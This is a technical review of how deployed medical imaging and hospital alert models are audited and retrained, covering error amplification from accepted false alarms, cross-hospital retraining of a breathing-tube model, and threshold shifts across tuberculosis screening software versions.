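Experts can read fewer images if the audit samples more heavily where missed cases are likely. Suppose 40 of the 50 missed cases are among the 1,000 unflagged images with the highest scores. Experts could read half of those and 2% of the other 7,600, or 652 images in all. They would find about 20 of the 40 cases, each with a weight of 2. The weak point is the other ten cases, which the model confidently called healthy. Most such audits would find none of them and estimate sensitivity at about 92%. About one in six would find exactly one, with a weight of 50, and estimate sensitivity at about 83%.

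Weights also work only if every image has some chance of selection and the programme records that chance. Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, warn that a test of only the images a model is least sure about will probably overstate its errors, because those images are harder than average. They correct for this bias with weights and consider it far more harmful in testing than in training. The correction may be undesirable in training, since *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (2021) reports that the bias can help neural networks learn, although it can hurt simpler models.

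The weighting is harder when some people don't turn up. In a cervical screening study in India, *Effectiveness of VIA, Pap, and HPV DNA Testing*, the researchers invited a random share of the women with negative results for a closer examination. Of the 781 women who came, 670 had a biopsy with a result. The researchers weighted these 670 to represent all 781, and then the whole group of 2,331. This assumes that women who refused a biopsy had about the same risk as women with the same screening results who accepted, which may not be true.

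### A real audit, and minimum numbers for each group

*Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reports an audit of a Google retinal model that had screened more than 600,000 people. About once a quarter, the researchers drew some 400 photographs at random from all the sites using the model, regardless of the model's result. The published results cover 4,537 patients at 45 sites of one hospital group between 2019 and mid-2023. Three ophthalmologists graded each photograph, for a total of at least 13,600 readings.

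The model's sensitivity for severe disease was 97.0%, with a plausible range from 92.6% to 99.2%. This is reassuring, and much better evidence than a check of flagged images alone. But the audit found only 146 severe cases in four and a half years, or about eight a quarter. If an update had lowered the sensitivity by ten percentage points, the next quarter's sample would probably have contained one extra missed case. Brant and colleagues also left out photographs the three graders could not agree on, which are likely to be the hardest.

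A random sample can contain very few people from a small clinic or a minority group, so a programme may set a minimum for each. The minimum should be a number of diseased cases, because 100 photographs at the Indian rate of 3.7% would include only about four severe cases. If the British mammography study's figure of 150 to 200 diseased cases per group also holds for retinas, each group would need 4,000 to 5,400 gradable photographs, about as many as the whole Indian audit. Few programmes could manage that for every site. They could pool similar sites or collect cases over several years, but either would make it harder to notice a fault at one clinic soon after an update.

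Extra images from small groups also need lower weights when the programme calculates its overall accuracy, or those groups will count for too much. A minimum sample size can be too small if it includes unusable photographs. In India, the model rejected 33% of photographs of people over 60 as ungradable, compared with 15% for younger people, so an audit needs to collect more photographs from older patients to get the same number of usable ones.

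## Hospital alerts: when a model's errors become its next labels

An audit of unflagged images shows what a model missed, but it does not catch wrong labels on flagged images, which experts often label after seeing the model's answer. If an expert accepts a false alarm, the model's error becomes a label, and the next version trains on it. Researchers call this error amplification.

The best-studied examples are hospital alert systems, which use patient records such as blood tests and heart rates, rather than images, to warn staff that a patient may soon deteriorate or die. Wrong labels enter the training data in the same way for image models, so the same arithmetic applies. The damage may differ in size, because it depends on how often people follow a wrong output, and radiologists reading scans may do so more or less often than doctors on a ward.

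### How a false alarm becomes a label

Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, give the example of a model that predicts which intensive-care patients will die. Suppose it wrongly predicts death for a patient whom treatment would have saved. Doctors who trust the model may switch to palliative care, which aims to comfort rather than cure, and the patient dies. The hospital's records then show the death the model predicted.

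To simplify this, the group assumes that when the model gives a false positive, the patient's label changes from negative to positive with probability *p*, and that all other labels stay correct. Each new version then trains on labels corrupted by the previous version's false positives. *p* depends on how often people follow a wrong output and how often doing so changes what the hospital records. With images, following a wrong output changes the record automatically, since a radiologist who reports pneumonia because the model marked it has already created the wrong label.

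Suppose a model reads 10,000 images, of which 1,000 show disease. It misses none of these but wrongly flags 10% of the 9,000 healthy images, or 900. If *p* is 0.5, the experts accept 450 of the false alarms:

| | Labelled diseased | Labelled healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diseased, flagged | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Healthy, flagged | 450 | 450 | 900 |
| Healthy, not flagged | 0 | 8,100 | 8,100 |
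| Total | 1,450 | 8,550 | 10,000 |

Of the 1,450 positive labels, 450 (31%) are wrong. By these labels, the model raised only 450 false alarms on 8,550 healthy images, so its specificity appears to be 94.7% when it is really 90%.

The number of false alarms can then grow even if the next version ranks images as before. Suppose the maker accepts 90% specificity and, hoping to catch more disease, resets the threshold to that level after each batch. On the new labels, 90% specificity allows 855 false alarms. Only 450 are counted under those labels, so the maker lowers the threshold until the model flags another 405 healthy images. The true number of false alarms rises from 900 to 1,305, or 14.5% of healthy images.

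If *r* is the false-positive rate the maker aims for and *f* is the true current rate, the next true rate is *r* + *p*(1 − *r*)*f*. With *r* at 10%, repeated updates give:

| *p* | True rate at the start | After 1 update | After 5 updates | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 10.9% | 11.0% | 11.0% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 14.5% | 18.0% | 18.2% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 18.1% | 37.8% | 52.6% |
| 1 | 10% | 19.0% | 46.9% | 100% |

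If experts reject half of the false alarms, the damage levels off. If they accept all of them, the model eventually flags everyone, while its measured specificity stays at 90%.

This calculation is simplified, but an earlier study by the same group, *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020), found a similar pattern with real intensive-care records. The researchers reset the threshold after each update to keep the apparent false-positive rate at 20%. The true false-positive rate kept rising, while the AUC stayed about the same because the model still ranked patients in much the same order. The rise was considerably slower when simulated doctors sometimes relied on their own judgement.

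### The intensive-care simulations

For the 2022 study, Adam and colleagues used records of about 31,000 stays in a Boston intensive-care unit to simulate a model that predicts death within 48 hours. They trained it on the first three years of data, retrained it every year for two decades, and tested each version on the following year's patients. In most of the experiments they set *p* to 1, as if no doctor ever overruled the model, which they describe as a worst case. The results can therefore help identify which design choices make error amplification worse, but they are a poor guide to how fast a real model would decline.

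The choice of threshold made a large difference. The threshold with the best initial F1 score gave a false-positive rate of 0.19, while a higher threshold with a slightly lower F1 score gave a rate of 0.09. After the first few years, the model with the higher threshold had the better AUC on average, because it had added fewer wrong labels to its own training data. However, a higher threshold misses more patients. The group suggests first deciding what performance is clinically acceptable, then simulating several updates with each acceptable threshold and choosing the one with the best average score.

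Human correction worked better than a higher threshold. The researchers compared a model with a false-positive rate of 0.2 and a *p* of 0.5 with one that had a rate of 0.1 and a *p* of 1. Both added about the same number of wrong labels to the first update, but the model with human correction deteriorated considerably less. Raising the threshold removes only borderline false positives, whereas a person who catches half of the errors at random also catches some that the model was confident about.

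The group tested five models of different sizes, from logistic regression (a weighted sum of the inputs, converted to a probability) to a network with four hidden layers. Size had no clear effect at a false-positive rate of 0.1, but at 0.2 the larger models deteriorated much faster. Large networks are better at fitting both right and wrong labels, and with clean labels the largest model was more accurate than logistic regression once it had enough data.

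Image models are usually far larger than any of these, and a very simple model would rarely be good enough to replace them. Developers can still use dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, or weight decay, which penalises large weights. Both substantially reduced error amplification in the simulation.

Many small updates were significantly worse than a few large ones when each retraining used only a recent window of data, but no worse when it used everything collected so far. Older labels dilute the new errors, a protection that is lost when a model is fine-tuned on new images alone. In the worked example, adding the 10,000 new images to 40,000 older ones with correct labels and the same share of disease would reduce the share of wrong positive labels from 31% to 8%.

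Retraining a model can be worse than leaving it alone. In the 2020 study, a model retrained every year on clean labels did much better than one trained only once. But when the retrained model's false positives corrupted the new labels, it did worse than the model that was never updated.

### When a correct alert looks like a mistake

A correct alert can also distort the labels. If staff act on it and save the patient, the records show someone who looked likely to die but survived, so the alert looks like a false alarm. The next version of the model then learns that such patients are safer than they are. Adam and colleagues exclude this from their definition of error amplification because it starts from a correct prediction and requires different remedies.

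Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, simulated this process with data from two US hospital systems. In one simulation, only 5% of correct alerts prevented a death. After one retraining, the mortality model's AUC was 0.74, compared with 0.82 without any intervention. With the threshold set to catch 90% of deaths, its specificity was 0.27 instead of 0.44. HealthDay (2023) reports that in the published version of the study, models lost 9% to 39% of their specificity after one retraining.

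Prevented deaths may not explain the whole loss, because the simulation also assumed that 1% of the patients correctly rated as low-risk would die because staff paid them less attention. Such deaths are hard to predict from a patient's condition on arrival, so a model that must still catch 90% of all deaths needs a lower threshold, which causes more false alarms.

One model can also distort the labels for another. Vaid and colleagues simulated a hospital that used a model to prevent kidney injury and later trained a new model to predict death. Some patients survived because the first model helped prevent their kidney injury, so the second model learned from altered outcomes. Its specificity fell from 0.63 to 0.58 when 5% of the first model's correct alerts worked, and to 0.54 when half did.

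Treatment cannot change whether a patient had a disease when the hospital took the image, so Vaid and colleagues consider diagnostic models immune to this kind of label change. But the label is often a reader's opinion, which the model can influence. Some image models also use later events as labels. If a model flags a precancerous growth and a doctor removes it, the cancer that would have confirmed the warning never appears.

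### An estimate from a working hospital

CHARTwatch is an alert system that St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto has used since October 2020 to predict which patients on its medical wards will deteriorate. To help decide whether to retrain it, Colacci, Adam and colleagues followed 100 consecutive alerts by surveying clinicians and reviewing patients' charts (*Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, poster, 2025). Clinicians had expected 36 of the alerts, agreed with another 30 and disagreed with 34.

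The researchers then simulated retraining under a range of assumptions. In the version closest to what they had observed, an alert had about a 10% chance of saving the patient. Each retraining lowered the AUC by less than 2%, far less than the drop from 0.82 to 0.74 in the simulation by Vaid and colleagues. But the losses added up over repeated retrainings. Five losses of 0.015 each, for example, would reduce an AUC of 0.85 to about 0.78.

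The CHARTwatch estimate is the best available evidence that the worst simulated losses are not typical, but it comes from one hospital, and the retraining was simulated. The AUC may also understate the damage at the threshold in use. In the simulation by Vaid and colleagues, a single retraining reduced the AUC by about 10% but the specificity by 39%. Most importantly for image models, the CHARTwatch estimate concerns patients whom correct alerts saved. It does not measure how often a false alarm becomes a label, so it gives no value for *p*.

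### Why a silent trial cannot reveal the problem

Before launch, a hospital often runs a silent trial, in which the model processes current patients but clinicians do not see its output. Google's mammography model went through one in London. A silent trial is a good way to measure a model's accuracy on local patients, but it cannot reveal error amplification. Clinicians cannot follow output they do not see, so *p* is zero, and the wrong labels begin only once the output is shown to them. In the worked example, a silent trial would correctly measure a specificity of 90%, however long it ran.

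The trial is still useful as a baseline. Adam and colleagues suggest comparing an unchanged model's apparent sensitivity before and after launch. Suppose the model really detects 800 of 1,000 diseased cases. If experts accept 450 false alarms as real disease, it appears to detect 1,250 of 1,450, and its apparent sensitivity rises from 80% to 86%. Because the model is the same, the rise must come from something else, such as its influence on the labels.

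Such a jump in agreement could also occur because the model helps experts find disease that they used to miss, in which case the new labels would be right. Only a reference standard that the model cannot influence can show whether the experts are finding more disease or repeating the model's errors.

### How often image readers adopt a model's mistakes

For image readers, *p* depends on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion when it is wrong. The retinal pre-label experiment could not measure this bias because nobody knew which accepted marks were wrong. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) came closer with a trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*. Eight pathologists diagnosed the same 658 cases with and without an AI model, in sessions four weeks apart. The researchers knew the correct diagnosis for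 each case from sources such as the final surgical specimen.

The AI was wrong on only 15 cases. With eight pathologists, that gave 120 observations in which someone saw a wrong answer. The final diagnosis matched the wrong answer in 93 of them, or 78%. This does not mean that the AI misled the pathologists 93 times, because they might have made the same mistake alone. The trial can check this, since each pathologist also diagnosed each case without the AI:

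| Diagnosis without the AI | Wrong with the AI | Right with the AI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 12 | 22 | 34 |
| Wrong | 82 | 4 | 86 |
| Total | 94 | 26 | 120 |

In 81 of the 93 matches, the pathologist had also been wrong without the AI. (The table shows 82 because one pathologist who was wrong both times gave a different wrong answer from the AI's.) In the other 12, the pathologist changed a right diagnosis to the AI's wrong one. The AI could mislead pathologists only where they would otherwise have been right, so a better estimate of its influence is 12 out of the 34 such cases, or 35%.

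Some of those 12 pathologists might have changed their minds on a second reading anyway, but this effect is probably small, because only 4 of the 86 wrong diagnoses changed to right ones. The small sample is a larger source of uncertainty. The 34 observations come from at most 15 cases, and even if they were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 50%. The rate also varied by task, from 0 of 3 when pathologists had to decide whether tissue was cancerous to 4 of 6 when they had to name the type of lung cancer.

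If *p* were 0.35 for false alarms, the false-positive rate in the worked example would level off at 14.6%. *p* could be very different in a clinic. Its AI may be wrong more often than this one, which could make readers more sceptical, and its readers may have less time than those in a trial.

The AI raised the pathologists' accuracy from 83.2% to 91.7%, but mainly on cases that the model already got right. On the cases it got wrong, the pathologists gave the right diagnosis 34 times without the AI and 26 times with it. A maker who retrained the model on the AI-assisted diagnoses would have more accurate labels on average, but slightly worse ones for the cases the model gets wrong, and a model can correct its mistakes only by training on those cases.

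The trial also shows why a jump in apparent accuracy is ambiguous. The AI's answers matched about 84% of the diagnoses pathologists made without it and 93% of those they made with it, but its true accuracy was 97.7% in both cases. Most of the jump came from pathologists correcting their own mistakes.

### Keeping the model's errors out of the labels

The most direct remedy is to have experts label some images without seeing the model's output. Adam and colleagues suggest recording clinicians' opinions just before and just after they see a prediction, as the knee study later did. They would do this for only a random fraction of patients, to avoid slowing everyone's work.

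Even a modest share of independent labels can limit the damage. Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, studied models that retrain on a growing collection of data, in which people supply *m* new labels each round and the current model supplies *k*. They proved that a bias, such as calling too many images diseased, can never grow beyond

δ × (*m* + *k*)/*m*

where δ is the most that one round of training can add to the bias already in the labels. If δ is one percentage point and people supply half of the new labels, the bias stays within two points however many rounds follow. If they supply a tenth, the limit is ten points. The proof assumes that the kinds of images do not change and that the human labels keep to the original standard, so it does not cover drift. It also limits only the average bias, which can stay small while the model gets many individual images wrong.

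A biopsy or another laboratory test is better still, because a biopsy prompted by a false alarm usually comes back negative, which corrects the label. Biopsies do not correct the labels of patients who never have one, and training only on biopsied patients brings back the selection bias described in the previous section. The person who reads the biopsy should also not see the model's answer.

Hospitals also need to record which model output each reader saw, which version of the model produced it, and whether it appeared before or after the reader's first opinion. In the University of Michigan article *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?*, Akhil Vaid calls on health systems to start tracking the patients whom predictions affect. Without such records, a developer cannot tell which labels the model influenced and may have to treat every flagged case as suspect.

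Removing suspect cases is the simplest remedy, but it is hard to tell which labels are wrong. Adam and colleagues tested three automatic methods for finding wrong labels on income and loan data. On the income data, the methods found random errors more easily than errors caused by the model. On the loan data, none did better than chance at finding the model's errors. Dropping every case the model had flagged worked best in the intensive-care simulation.

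Dropping every flagged image removes too much. In the worked example, the 1,900 flagged images include all 1,000 diseased images as well as the 450 wrong labels. The 8,100 images left would all be healthy, so the next version would have to learn about disease entirely from old data. If the disease had begun to look different, which is a common reason to retrain, the model would not learn the change. The good result in the simulation may also be partly due to the data, since Adam and colleagues found in 2020 that dropping flagged cases improved the AUC on these records even when no labels were wrong.

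A fix for one kind of label change can make the other worse. Because an alert might have prevented deterioration, Colacci and colleagues removed patients who had an alert but did not deteriorate, and found that this may help. In the worked example, the same rule would delete the 450 false alarms that experts caught and keep the 450 they accepted.

A developer can avoid both problems by having experts relabel a random sample of the flagged images without seeing the model's output. If they relabelled 190 of the 1,900 flagged images, they would find about 100 diseased and 90 healthy ones. The developer could then drop the other flagged images and give each relabelled one a weight of 10, which would keep the right balance of disease and false alarms in the training data. This would require 190 extra readings and leave less variety among the flagged images. Any mistakes the experts make without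 the model's influence would remain.

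## Breathing tubes in 23 hospitals: retraining from site to site

Experts need time to label images without seeing the model's output, so a hospital needs to know how few labels are enough. The strongest evidence that a small set of labels can help comes from a study of breathing tubes by Chen, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2025) in *NEJM AI*. They used chest X-rays of 2,313 adults in intensive care at 23 hospitals in 12 countries, and two radiologists read each X-ray. Each hospital that took part in the retraining supplied only 50 X-rays for it.

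### What the model measures

An endotracheal tube runs through the mouth into the windpipe and carries air from a ventilator. If it goes in too far, it can enter the branch to one lung and leave the other without air. According to Rajpurkar Lab's *MAIDA*, a project that shares medical images between countries, 7% to 15.5% of tubes are in the wrong place. Radiologists check the distance on an X-ray from the tube's tip to the carina, where the windpipe divides. *Evaluation of the impact of artificial intelligence-assisted image interpretation*, a British study of clinicians reading these X-rays, counts 3 to 7 cm as correct.

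The model estimates this distance, and its error is the gap between its figure and the radiologists'. Osaka Metropolitan University's *Improving Medical AI Accuracy through Continual Learning* (2025), an account by one of the participating institutions, gives the mean error for three versions:

| Version | New training images from the hospital itself | New training images from other hospitals | Mean error |
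|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0 | 0 | 16.39 mm |
| Fine-tuned at one hospital | 50 | 0 | 12.49 mm |
| Retrained from hospital to hospital | 50 | up to 1,050 | 10.58 mm |

Fifty local images were therefore enough for two-thirds of the total improvement. The version that had passed from hospital to hospital, here called the travelling model, beat local fine-tuning at 21 of 22 hospitals. If the two methods were equally good and the hospitals' results were independent, the travelling model would win at 21 or more hospitals about once in 180,000 tries. The results are not quite independent, because a lucky training run early in the chain could help at all the later hospitals. Still, a few unusual hospitals can't explain the lower average.

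An error of 10 mm is large when the correct range is 40 mm wide. Suppose a tube sits in the middle of that range and the errors follow a bell curve. The original model would report the tube as misplaced 33% of the time, the locally tuned model 20% and the travelling model 13%.

Real errors probably do not follow a bell curve. *FactCheXcker* (Heiman, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested a similar model from the same Harvard laboratory. The model's mean error was 9.4 mm, but its largest was over 12 cm, and the errors varied almost twice as much as they would on a bell curve with that mean. The group's radiologists also reviewed 20 failures of the wider system that used this model. In 12, the system had confused the breathing tube with another tube, and in 7, haze on the X-ray hid the carina.

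A few mistakes of this size can change the mean error substantially. If the error on one X-ray in 50 fell from 120 mm to 25 mm, the mean would fall by 1.9 mm, which is the whole gap between local tuning and the travelling model. A doctor would probably notice an error of 12 cm but not one of 1 cm, so a hospital should also check how often each version puts a tube on the wrong side of the 3 cm or 7 cm limit.

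### Whether the gain came from more images

By the end of the chain, the travelling model had trained on 22 × 50 = 1,100 new X-rays, while each locally tuned model had trained on 50. The comparison shows that a hospital usually gets a better model by adding other hospitals' images to its own, but not that training on them in sequence is the best way to use them.

Doctor Penguin's *Week 262*, a newsletter that Chen and Rajpurkar write with the cardiologist Eric Topol, reports that performance improved progressively as more hospitals contributed. The number of images alone could explain this, because each hospital added another 50, but their variety may matter too. If one X-ray in 50 shows a second tube that could confuse the model, a hospital's own set of 50 has a 36% chance of including no such X-rays, while a set of 1,100 would include about 22. If a hospital rarely uses a certain kind of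 tube, its model could learn about that tube only from other hospitals' X-rays.

None of the three versions used pooled training, in which developers shuffle all 1,100 X-rays together and train on the whole collection. If a pooled model had the same error as the one retrained from site to site, training in sequence would have done no harm and the gain would have come from the images. Finding out whether their number or their variety mattered would take another version, trained on 1,100 X-rays from a single hospital. *Institutionally Distributed Deep Learning Networks* (2017) describes a fuller design for four institutions, comparing models trained at each institution alone, a pooled model, a model passed along once and a model passed around repeatedly.

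Heiman and colleagues come closest to supplying a pooled result. They started with CarinaNet, a model developed in Réunion and described in *Image augmentation and automated measurement of endotracheal-tube-to-carina distance on chest radiographs* (Oliver, Renou and colleagues, 2023). They fine-tuned it on 1,100 intensive-care X-rays from 22 hospitals. Those totals match the travelling model's training set, although Heiman and colleagues describe theirs only as a private collection. Their 9.4 mm error is lower than 10.58 mm, but they measured it on X-rays from one Boston hospital, which may have been easier, so we can't tell from the two figures which method is better.

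Other work suggests that pooling the data would do at least as well. *Continual learning in medical image analysis*, a survey by Kumari, Chauhan and colleagues (2025), reports that training on all the data together gives the highest average performance, and that plain fine-tuning on one dataset after another gives the lowest. The extra images therefore most likely produced the gain in the breathing-tube result, and training in sequence probably either preserved that gain or lost a little of it.

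Retraining one model at each hospital in turn lets the images stay where they are, which avoids many of the privacy rules that make pooling them hard. A small hospital also benefits from a large training set without collecting one. The main alternative is federated learning. As *A multi-center distributed learning approach for Parkinson's disease classification* explains, a central server sends every hospital a copy of the model, each hospital trains its copy, and the server combines the results and sends them out again, usually for many rounds. Passing one model along needs no central server, and Doctor Penguin recommends it for hospitals with limited computing facilities.

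### The order of the hospitals

Training a model at one hospital after another brings back the problem of catastrophic forgetting. In *Multi-Institutional Deep Learning Modeling Without Sharing Patient Data*, Sheller et al. (2018) studied the outlining of brain tumours and listed two major disadvantages of passing a model from institution to institution once. The model forgets earlier patterns, and its performance drops as the number of institutions grows. In the breathing-tube study, performance instead rose over 22 hospitals.

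The tasks may explain part of the difference. In the breathing-tube study, the model measured the distance between the same two points at every hospital, so what it learned at one was mostly useful at the next. The chain also began with a working model, and brief training on 50 images can change such a model only to a limited extent. A chain in which each hospital added a new disease would be a much harder test. Kumari and colleagues expect new classes to be the most difficult kind of change for continual learning.

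An average that improves at every step can also hide forgetting. Suppose three hospitals retrain a model in turn and test every version on their own images, with these mean errors in millimetres:

| Trained so far at | Hospital A | Hospital B | Hospital C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 17 | 16 | 16.3 |
| A | 11 | 15 | 15 | 13.7 |
| A and B | 13 | 11 | 14 | 12.7 |
| A, B and C | 14 | 12 | 10 | 12.0 |

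The average error falls throughout, but hospital A's error rises from 11 to 14 mm after its own turn, and hospital B's rises from 11 to 12 mm. The mean of these two changes, 2 mm, is a measure of forgetting called backward transfer. Hospital A would do better to keep the version it had after its own turn, even though the final version is best on average.

The 21 wins are evidence against severe forgetting only if every hospital tested the final version. If each hospital tested the version just trained on its own images, the results would miss any forgetting caused by training at later hospitals. The best check is to run the chain several times in different orders and compare each hospital's error when it comes early with its error when it comes late. A hospital outside the chain is a better test of how the model will do somewhere new, but Chen and colleagues held out only one, which is too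 few to measure how much results vary between hospitals.

Visiting each site repeatedly reduces the influence of the order of visits. Sheller et al. describe sending the model round all the institutions many times, with a fixed amount of training at each stop. *HarmonyTM* applies this to Parkinson's disease at 83 centres, 21 of which had fewer than five brain scans to train on. The researchers drew a new order for each of 30 cycles and let the model pass through each centre's data only once per cycle. This imitates the shuffling in pooled training, because no centre is always last. It takes 2,490 training sessions, compared with 83 for a single pass. The researchers ran every session on one computer, but hospitals would have to arrange each handover.

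### Labels made for a study, and places instead of years

The breathing-tube labels were probably better than most hospitals would get from routine work. Two radiologists read each X-ray for the study, which also shows where experts disagree. Many hospitals could do the same for 100 readings. A hospital that instead took the distances from its daily reports might be training on hurried estimates, or on the model's own figures if radiologists had seen those before writing their reports.

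The study was retrospective, so the X-rays already existed and the retrained model did not affect anyone's care. The study therefore can't show whether doctors using the travelling model would correct more misplaced tubes. As in a silent trial, error amplification also could not start.

Most of the X-rays came from 2021, so the sequence ran across hospitals rather than years. Moving to another hospital imitates a sudden change, such as a new scanner or a different mix of patients, reasonably well, but it is a poor imitation of yearly retraining in one hospital, where doctors have been using the previous version of the model while producing the new labels. Forgetting may not matter to a hospital that has replaced its old scanner, since it may never need the model to read that scanner's images again. When a model is retrained from hospital to hospital, though, the first hospital still needs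 a model that works on its X-rays after the last round of retraining.

### Replaying old images

The most direct way to protect against forgetting is replay, which means training the model again on stored images from earlier hospitals. If each hospital sent five of its X-rays on with the model, the last of 22 hospitals would train it on 105 old X-rays as well as its own 50. Kumari and colleagues find that replay generally performs better than the other approaches, but that its need for old data makes it less suitable for medicine. Here, patients' images would leave their hospitals, which sending the model from site to site was meant to avoid.

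Some researchers store the features that the network extracts from the images instead of the images themselves. This takes less space, but an attacker with access to the model may be able to reconstruct an image from its features. Others train a second network to generate artificial images that resemble the old ones. This avoids transferring real images, but the generator needs its own training data, and 50 X-rays per hospital is very little. Storage is also a problem in pathology, where a single slide image can take up gigabytes. Kumari and colleagues describe a system that keeps only selected regions of each slide and stitches regions from several slides together for replay.

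### Penalising changes to important weights

A hospital can also protect old skills without passing on any images, by making some weights harder to change. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* introduced the best-known method, elastic weight consolidation. Before the model leaves a hospital, the method estimates how sharply its predictions there would change if each weight changed slightly. This gives an importance *F* for every weight. Training at the next hospital then minimises the usual error plus a penalty:

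penalty = (λ/2) × the sum over all weights of *F* × (new value − old value)²

The developer chooses λ, which sets how strongly the penalty protects the old skills. With λ at 2, moving a weight of importance 10 by 0.1 adds 0.1 to the penalty. Moving a weight of importance 0.1 by 1, ten times as far, adds the same amount. The network therefore learns mostly by adjusting weights that mattered little before. The developer has to store an old value and an importance for each weight, which roughly triples the amount of stored data. A large λ can also prevent the network from learning much at the new hospital.

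Another method, learning without forgetting, protects the old model's outputs instead of its weights. The old model first scores the new hospital's images, and training then penalises the new model for moving far from those scores. This method doesn't need old images either. It works less well when the new images look very different from the old ones, because the old model may score them wrongly, and the penalty then preserves the errors that retraining was supposed to correct.

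*Continual Learning for Domain Adaptation in Chest X-ray Classification* (2020) tested both methods on a network trained on one large public collection of chest X-rays and then another. With either method, the network adapted to the second collection, and its performance on the first stayed close to that of a network trained on both together. This is encouraging, but the test covered only two collections. Over 22 hospitals, small losses could add up, or the penalties could leave the model too rigid to learn from the last few.

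### Separate parameters for each site

A developer can also leave the shared network unchanged and give each site a few parameters of its own. *CARL-CXR* (2026) does this for chest X-rays by adding a small trainable module, called an adapter, and a separate final layer for each dataset. Training for a new site cannot overwrite anything learned for an earlier one, because it doesn't change the weights the earlier site uses. Storage grows with every site, but the developer doesn't have to keep any images.

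The software must also use the right set of parameters for each image. That is simple inside one hospital but harder when an image arrives without a record of its origin, so *CARL-CXR* adds a step that chooses the adapter. A new hospital has no adapter until someone labels images there.

The greater drawback is that strict separation prevents hospitals from benefiting from one another's images. In the breathing-tube study, the model did better at 21 of 22 hospitals when it had also trained on images from other hospitals. A model with a frozen core and private adapters would probably have lost most of that gain. Every hospital would also run a different version, and someone would have to test each one and a regulator may have to consider it.

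## Tuberculosis screening: what a new version does to a fixed threshold

Hospitals that share one model still have to test every new version of it. Comparing AUCs is not enough, because an update can shift the scores and so change how a fixed threshold performs, as the machine upgrade in Grampian did. The clearest evidence comes from tuberculosis (TB) screening, where several groups have run successive versions of the same product on the same chest X-rays.

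Tuberculosis (TB) is a bacterial infection, usually of the lungs. In a typical screening programme, software scores each person's chest X-ray, and people who score above a threshold give sputum for a laboratory test. The test detects the bacteria or their DNA, so the reference standard does not depend on how anyone reads the image. Many countries with a lot of TB have few radiologists. Since 2021, the World Health Organization (WHO) has recommended such software in place of human readers for people aged 15 and over.

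### One threshold, three versions

CAD4TB, made by the Dutch company Delft Imaging, scores X-rays from 0 to 100, and a new version comes out about once a year. Fehr, Gunda and colleagues (2023), in *CAD4TB software updates*, ran versions 5, 6 and 7 on the X-rays of 9,912 people in a rural district of KwaZulu-Natal, South Africa. Laboratory tests confirmed TB in 99 of them. At a threshold of 40, the results were:

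| Version | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity | Cases missed | People sent for a sputum test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.78 | 79.8% | 57.4% | 20 | about 2,680 |
| 6 | 0.79 | 88.9% | 33.3% | 11 | about 4,550 |
| 7 | 0.80 | 66.7% | 84.6% | 33 | about 1,020 |

The differences in AUC could easily be due to chance, but the median score changed a lot, from 28 in version 5 to 35 in version 6 and 11 in version 7.

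A clinic that upgraded from version 5 to version 6 and left the threshold at 40 would find 9 more cases but order about 1,870 more tests, or 208 for each extra case. Upgrading from version 6 to version 7 would save about 3,530 tests and miss 22 more people with TB. (These counts assume that the score alone decides who is tested and that everyone can produce sputum, which 11% of those asked could not.)

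The second upgrade would leave 22 more people with TB untested, and they would not appear in any figure the clinic collects. The clinic could easily take the upgrade for a success, because the laboratory's workload would fall by more than three-quarters and the share of tests that came back positive would rise from 1.9% to 6.5%.

Fehr and colleagues then looked for the threshold at which each version came closest to the sensitivity of a senior radiologist:

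| Reader | Threshold | Sensitivity | Cases missed | People sent for a sputum test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 5 | 40 | 79.8% | 20 | about 2,680 |
| Version 6 | 47 | 82.8% | 17 | about 2,350 |
| Version 7 | 20 | 79.8% | 20 | about 3,320 |
| Radiologist | – | 80.8% | 19 | about 2,000 |

Moving the threshold restored the sensitivity. Version 7 still needed about 640 more tests than version 5 to find the same number of cases, even though it had the highest AUC.

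The comparison may overstate version 5's performance because of the partial verification bias described earlier. People gave sputum only if they had symptoms or an abnormal X-ray, with "abnormal" in practice meaning a version 5 score above 25. Anyone with TB who had no symptoms and scored 25 or lower was not tested, so their case is not among the 99.

### Better versions with the same problem

The new versions were about as accurate as the old ones in KwaZulu-Natal and clearly more accurate elsewhere, but even there some needed a new threshold. Qin, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing different versions of computer-aided detection products when reading chest X-rays*, tested two products on 12,890 X-rays from screening centres in Dhaka, Bangladesh. Laboratory tests had found TB in 4,308 of the people X-rayed. The AUC of CAD4TB rose from 0.823 in version 6 to 0.903 in version 7, and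 that of qXR, made by the Indian company Qure.ai, rose from 0.872 in version 2 to 0.906 in version 3.

If a programme had kept CAD4TB's threshold at 60 through the upgrade, sensitivity would have fallen from 92% to 88%. In this sample, that means about 170 more missed cases and 1,500 fewer tests. qXR's threshold would have needed almost no change. The threshold for 90% sensitivity was 61 in the old version and 60 in the new one, and specificity at that sensitivity rose from 66.8% to 74.2%.

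The average qXR score had also fallen, by 7.7 points, but mostly among people without TB. Their median dropped from 28.8 to 12.0, while the median for people with TB fell only from 91.5 to 89.0. A change in the average score is therefore a reason to check the threshold, but it does not show that the threshold is wrong.

Codlin, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of different Lunit INSIGHT CXR software versions when reading chest radiographs*, found scores moving the other way. They ran versions 3.1 and 3.9 of this South Korean product, which scores from 0 to 1, on X-rays of 2,708 people in Ho Chi Minh City, 280 of whom had TB. The median score rose from 0.35 to 0.61:

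| Version | Threshold | Cases found | Cases missed | People sent for a test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 0.217 | 253 | 27 | 1,568 |
| 3.9 | 0.217 | 270 | 10 | 2,138 |
| 3.9 | 0.480 | 253 | 27 | 1,633 |

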